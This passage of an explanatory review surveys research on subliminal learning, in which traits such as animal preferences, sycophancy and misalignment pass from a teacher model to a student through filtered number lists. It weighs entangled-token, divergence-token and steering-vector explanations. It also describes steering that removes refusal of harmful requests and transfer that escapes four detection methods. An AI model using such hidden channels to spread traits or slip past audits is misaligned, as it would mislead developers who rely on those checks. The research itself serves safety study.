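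However, as Geiger and colleagues warned, steering can control a model without showing how it normally works. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-7B in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. Steering lowered the model's refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 3%. Refusal still fell to 9% when they let steering act through only about 4% of the later connections, and it returned to 98% when they blocked those connections. This showed how steering takes effect, but not how the model refuses without it.

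They therefore ran a separate test on the model's ordinary behaviour. For refusal, they disabled the earlier connections that supply the steering direction, then restored only the activation's component along that direction. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, so steering seems to act on something the model normally uses to refuse. For sycophancy, replacing only the component along the sycophancy steering direction accounted for less than a third of the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions, although steering along that direction halved the sycophancy score.

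## How did he explain hidden traits passing between models, and did the explanation hold?

A model can pick up a trait by accident during fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune one model on text written by another, after filtering out anything unwanted. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between the models despite this filtering.

Researchers told a model, called the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They kept only the outputs in a strict number format and fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

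The same thing happened with other animals, with trees and with misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour), and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search them, but neither approach reliably revealed the trait. Transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. For instance, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. The numbers therefore seem to carry patterns specific to one model, rather than a hint about owls that any model could pick up.

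The team also proved that if both models start from the same settings, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. The proof doesn't identify the patterns in the numbers or explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Later in 2025, Zur, Bau and four others proposed that traits transfer because particular numbers are linked to particular animals inside the model. Later experiments support only part of this explanation. Such links exist, at least weakly, but a trait can pass between models without the linked numbers.

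### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, although their meanings seem unrelated. Their main example is "owl" and "087". They suggest that subliminal learning happens in three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" in everything the teacher writes afterwards, even in lists of numbers.
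2. This also raises the probability of "087", so "087" appears more often in the training data.
3. The student learns to write "087" more often, which also raises its probability of writing "owl".

The team expects such links because of the last step in a language model's computation. Every token t has a fixed list of numbers, its output vector uₜ. The model compares its final activation h with each output vector and gives the token a score:

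score(t) = h · uₜ

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities. Suppose the output vector is (1, 0) for "owl" and (0.6, 0.8) for "087". Adding (2, 0) to h raises the score of "owl" by 2 and the score of "087" by 1.2. If the vector for "087" were (0, 1), at a right angle to the one for "owl", the score of "087" would not change.

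A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of numbers in an activation, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Zur and colleagues hypothesise that this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, forces some unrelated tokens to overlap.

Readers of the post objected that the limit is weaker than it sounds. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, it is typically about 0.016 in size. A shortage of dimensions therefore forces only slight overlaps, and a strong link between "owl" and "087" would have to come from where training happened to place those two vectors. The team did not report in the post how similar the two vectors are.

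### Testing the hypothesis

Zur and colleagues ran most of their tests on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct model. To find entangled numbers, they told the model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and checked which number had the highest probability among the possible answers. They then did the reverse, which they call subliminal prompting, by telling the model to love the number 087 and asking for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1%, putting it among the five most likely tokens. With "You love the number 23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

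Subliminal prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning. Both methods worked for bear, cat and penguin, and neither worked for bull, dog or lion. The team takes this overlap as a sign that entanglement drives both, but some animals may be easier to induce by any method.

Prompting also doesn't directly test the third step. The number is in the model's input, so the model processes it through every layer before naming an animal. The link could arise at any point in that processing, not only in the output vectors.

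To check the second step, the team looked at the lists from the original subliminal learning experiments with the same model. For most animals, the numbers entangled with that animal appeared more often in its lists than in the others. The team could often tell from these frequencies which animal a set of lists came from. This method failed for some animals, such as elephants, for which subliminal learning had also worked poorly.

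However, a number can become more frequent without passing on the trait. In the original experiments, shuffling the numbers within or across lists sharply reduced the transfer, even though each number's overall frequency stayed the same. Readers of the post pointed out that this suggests most of the signal depends on where the numbers appear and what comes before them.

Zur and colleagues also tried to block the transfer. Each entangled number is improbable, but a teacher writes so many numbers that small differences add up. If a number's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, it should appear about 45 times in 30,000 numbers instead of 30. The team therefore had GPT-4.1 nano write lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%. The success rate of subliminal learning for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

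They concluded that improbable tokens contribute to subliminal learning but don't fully explain it. Even the drop to 28% is not clear evidence for entanglement, because the filter removes all improbable tokens, entangled or not.

### Can a trait pass without entangled tokens?

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They removed the entangled numbers from training, and students still acquired the trait. Students also acquired it when the teacher always wrote its single most probable token, so that the frequencies in the lists no longer reflected how probable the other tokens were.

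Schrodi and colleagues then looked for the tokens that do matter. Suppose a teacher model instructed to love cats has written a list of numbers, and researchers check what teachers with other favourite animals would have written at each position. The teachers disagree at roughly 5–18% of positions, and Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens there divergence tokens. After "378, 2", for example, the cat-loving teacher might narrowly favour "3" and a dog-loving one "8". This would explain how a trait can still be passed on without random sampling, since the instruction to love cats only has to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the teacher picks.

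Fine-tuning adjusts a student according to how badly it predicts each token, and researchers can mask a token by leaving it out of that calculation. The trait still passed when the team masked everything except the divergence tokens, but little or none of it passed when they masked only those tokens, even though the student still learned from most of the data. A divergence token depends on the text before it, so this account also fits the shuffling result, which is hard to explain if individual numbers carry the trait.

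Schrodi and colleagues therefore showed that entangled numbers are not necessary, but entanglement could still contribute. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) examined a different trait, preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens cut the transferred preference to about a quarter, which was within the noise. But the geometry of token entanglement still predicted which letter preferences transferred most strongly.

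The strongest causal evidence for overlapping output vectors comes from a different set-up, in Madl's *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026). Madl trained students to imitate a teacher that favoured a certain name, such as a company's, but left the name out of the training signal. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. In one model, Madl edited the name's output vector so that it was at right angles to its closest neighbours, and the leak collapsed. Random edits of the same size did not stop it. This shows that overlapping vectors can carry a preference, but the neighbours were often related to the name in meaning, so it does not show that "087" carries a preference for owls.

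### How does the student acquire the trait?

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how learning to predict numbers makes a student model favour owls. When the original research appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers still considered the mechanism unclear, Nature Asia reported.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on steering. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by an instruction to love an animal. This shift is a difference-in-means vector, the kind Zur used in his steering research. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

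They then tested whether this shift causes the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they dropped the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector instead, the trait passed. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

Under this account, no single number needs a special link to owls. The shift slightly changes many of the teacher's choices of numbers, in ways specific to that model, and the student learns to imitate those choices by making a similar shift. This would also explain why subliminal prompting and subliminal learning tend to work for the same animals. Across 16 animals in Qwen, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well steering worked and how well the trait passed to students. For the four animals where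 steering never worked, the trait did not pass to students at all.

Transfer also depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of LoRA, which determines how many extra parameters it trains. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

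The paper's title overstates the finding. In later experiments with the same model, researchers adjusted the size of the training steps for each rank and used up to a million examples. The trait then passed between models at every rank, and also when they fine-tuned the whole model, although higher ranks needed much more data.

The trait's dependence on context is a bigger problem for the entanglement hypothesis. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each request. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the same prompt but only 13% with an empty one. Output vectors are the same whatever the prompt, so overlap between them can't explain the difference by itself. The team traced most of the effect to early layers, and Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a single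 early layer was enough to pass on the trait.

### Did the promised new version appear?

The post's website still has a notice that a new version will appear "in the next week or two". That version was most likely *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, a paper for a 2025 interpretability workshop at the NeurIPS conference. Zur is the first of its ten authors, who include everyone who wrote the post. According to Velmurugan's *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), the workshop paper showed that similarity between output vectors identifies the numbers that work in prompting. The workshop paper therefore seems to supply the measurement readers had asked for.

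Velmurugan then tested how strong the links are, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1. The table gives average correlations across the animals:

| What the test compared | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the animal on the number and of the number on the animal | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of output vectors and effect of the number on the animal | 0.19 | 0.11 |

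The links are weak. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, so a case as dramatic as "23" and "cat" is probably not typical. In the blog post *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, Chauhan (2025) also reports that prompting worked to some degree for 52 of 56 animals, but that vector similarity barely predicted the size of the effect. The post credits the workshop paper to the wrong authors, so its figures deserve less weight.

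Velmurugan found no positive link in two small Qwen3 models, which split a three-digit number into three tokens. The main model in Zur's post belongs to the same family. If it splits numbers the same way, "087" would be three tokens, and the hypothesis would have to explain how a sequence of digits becomes entangled with an animal. The post lists multi-token sequences among its open questions.

Activation patching gives another reason to look beyond the output vectors. Velmurugan ran Llama on two prompts that named different numbers and copied an activation from one run into the other. Copying it halfway through the 70B model made the animal scores largely follow the copied activation. In the 8B model, copying at the halfway point had almost no effect, but copying in later layers had a strong one. So in the larger model, much of the number's influence on the answer is in place by the middle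 of the network, long before the model uses the output vectors.

These tests used prompting, so to connect them to fine-tuning, Velmurugan compared several measurements with published results on how well the traits of 16 animals had passed to student models. Vector similarity correlated with transfer at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, while steering effectiveness correlated at 0.77. The difference is uncertain with so few animals and one training run for each, but it favours the steering account.

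### What does this mean for AI safety?

Zur and colleagues warn that subliminal learning could plant hidden behaviours in models that people use, pass on private information unnoticed, or spread misalignment between models. They suggest that developers might one day find the tokens entangled with a sensitive concept and leave them out of the training data. This alone is unlikely to be enough, since Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still pass without the entangled numbers. In their experiments, rewording the teacher's prompts or mixing data from different teacher models with the same trait usually suppressed the transfer.

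The post also raises the question of whether abstract traits such as deception could become entangled with whole groups of tokens. Madl tested one such trait, sycophancy, and left the words that signal agreement or correction out of the training signal. Student models still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The transfer depended mainly on the network's inner layers rather than the output vectors, and four methods of checking for it failed. A developer who searched only for entangled tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was safe.
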